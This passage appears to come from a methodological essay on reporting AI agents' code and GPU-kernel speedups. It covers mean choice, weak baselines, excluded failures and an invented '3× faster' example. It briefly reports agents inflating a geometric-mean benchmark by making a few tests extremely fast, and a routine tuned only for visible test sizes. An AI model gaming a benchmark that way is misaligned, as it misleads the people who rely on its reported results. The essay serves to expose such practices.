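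The 60% figure is probably too high. An AI assistant labeled the papers first, and a person then independently labeled a random sample of 30. A third reader settled 177 disagreements between them and sided with the person in 174. In the corrected sample, 45% of the papers on recursive self-improvement had a fully separate test and 14% had tested reruns, but there were only 22 such papers.

A fair comparison of two improvers gives both the same starting program and budget, then tests what each produces. Chen and colleagues cite one such test, from the MetaRSI system, in which the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Srikanth and colleagues ran one for AIDE², where the two improvers finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and reported the result as inconclusive. Most owners of a search loop only want a better program and don't need this test, but they shouldn't claim to have a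 better improver without it.

A long list of accepted changes is weak evidence that the program has improved at all. Chen and colleagues calculate how many changes a loop would accept if it scored 99 proposals that were all exactly as good as the starting program. If the scoring errors are independent, the second score is the highest so far with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on, so the expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. When all candidates are scored on the same test cases, their errors overlap and the number is usually lower.

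### Averages, weak starting programs and missing failures

Suppose an agent makes one task 16 times as fast and leaves three others unchanged. The ordinary average speedup is 4.75×, the geometric mean is 2.0× and the harmonic mean is 1.3×. If all four tasks originally took the same time, the harmonic mean is the actual speedup of the whole set. *GSO* (2025) introduced a benchmark that uses the harmonic mean because agents could raise the geometric mean by making a few tests extremely fast. The difference can be large in published results too. A table in *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists an average speedup of 10.2× and a geometric mean of 2.6× for the system KernelBlaster.

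Liu and colleagues average the fraction of running time saved, so a 2× speedup counts as 0.5 and a 100× speedup as 0.99. No single task can dominate this score. But a program that became slower scores zero, the same as an unchanged one, so a report has to state separately what share of tasks got slower. In *KernelBenchX*, 46.6% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, while the median speedup was almost exactly 1×.

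A kernel's speedup is also a poor guide to the whole program's speedup unless the report gives the kernel's share of the running time. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not measured that share.

A weak starting program inflates any gain measured against it. GPT-5.5's speedup over PyTorch on chained operations disappeared when Zhang and colleagues switched on a standard hardware feature, which affected about 24% of all KernelBench problems. When Liu and colleagues compared their agents with starting programs that had better build and run settings, scores fell by only 0.5 to 2.4 points. Repeating the comparison with a better-configured starting program can take just an afternoon, and a large gain that remains is much more believable.

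*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two speedups for the same set of kernels. The kernels were 11.2 times as fast as PyTorch's automatic compiler on the team's own chips, and 4.47 times as fast as the benchmark's official baseline on the official machines. The first figure is higher because the compiler took about 2.11 times as long as the official baseline and the team's chips ran about 1.19 times as fast as the official ones. The paper uses the official comparison as its headline result. It also reports the median, when and where each measurement was made, and that two kernels were slower than the baseline.

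Leaving failed attempts out of an average raises it even when the code is no better. *KEET* (2026) estimates speedup without counting attempts that produced no valid code after three retries. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the provider's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three tasks. The model scored 59.4% if these count as failures and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. A report can honestly give either figure if it explains how it treated the three stopped tasks.

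Excluding failures also makes comparisons between models unreliable. Zhang and colleagues average only over the problems a model solved. On the easiest problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75% and Kimi K2.6 solved 96%, so their averages cover different problems. *KernelBand* (2025) reports one average speedup for the correct kernels and another in which failures and slowdowns count as 1×. The second average suits users who would go back to the old code when the new kernel fails or is slower, if they can tell when to do so. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) keeps failed tasks in the total and counts a speedup as a success only above 1.05×, because smaller gains could be timing noise.

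### "3× faster" as a headline and as a full report

Take an invented example in which an agent speeds up five image-processing routines. The company announces that they are "3× faster".

| Routine | Visible speedup | Hidden speedup | Speedup over the current library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 6.6× | Wrong output | None |
| Resize | 2.4× | 2.0× | 1.6× |
| Rotate | 1.8× | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| Sharpen | 1.2× | 0.8× | 0.64× |
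| Compress | No correct candidate | Not tested | None |

The 3× is the ordinary average of the four visible speedups, with Compress left out. The last column differs from the hidden speedup because the search started from plain textbook versions, and the library that the company already uses is 1.25 times as fast. A full report would contain the following:

| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Five routines, images 256 to 8,192 pixels wide, one type of processor |
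| Starting programs | Textbook versions; the current library is 1.25× as fast |
| Visible gain | 2.0×, geometric mean of all five, with Compress counted as 1× |
| Hidden gain | 1.19×, calculated the same way with Blur also counted as 1×; 95% interval 1.17× to 1.21×, for timing noise only |
| Search | One run, 400 candidates scored |
| Feedback to the agent | Error messages and exact times at three visible sizes |
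| Uses of the hidden test | One, after freezing the programs |
| Routines that got worse | Two of five: one wrong, one slower |
| Causes | Blur skips the last column of images with an odd width; Sharpen has fast code only for the visible sizes |

The entry on uncertainty has to state which variation the interval covers. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same programs, an agent's overall score moved by about 1.5 points. When they reran two of the agents from the start, the scores varied more, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. A narrow interval from repeated timings therefore does not show what a second search would achieve.

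Someone who read only the headline would probably install all five routines and expect the work to take a third of the time, but Blur would damage some images and Sharpen would run slower than before. Someone who read the full report would install only Resize and Rotate and keep the library for the other three. If each routine takes 8 seconds with the library, the total would fall from 40 seconds to about 36, an overall speedup of 1.12×. A new search should start from the library's code, since its results have to beat that code. Because the company would have used the hidden test to choose the two routines, it would need to test them on new images before publishing the 1.12×.
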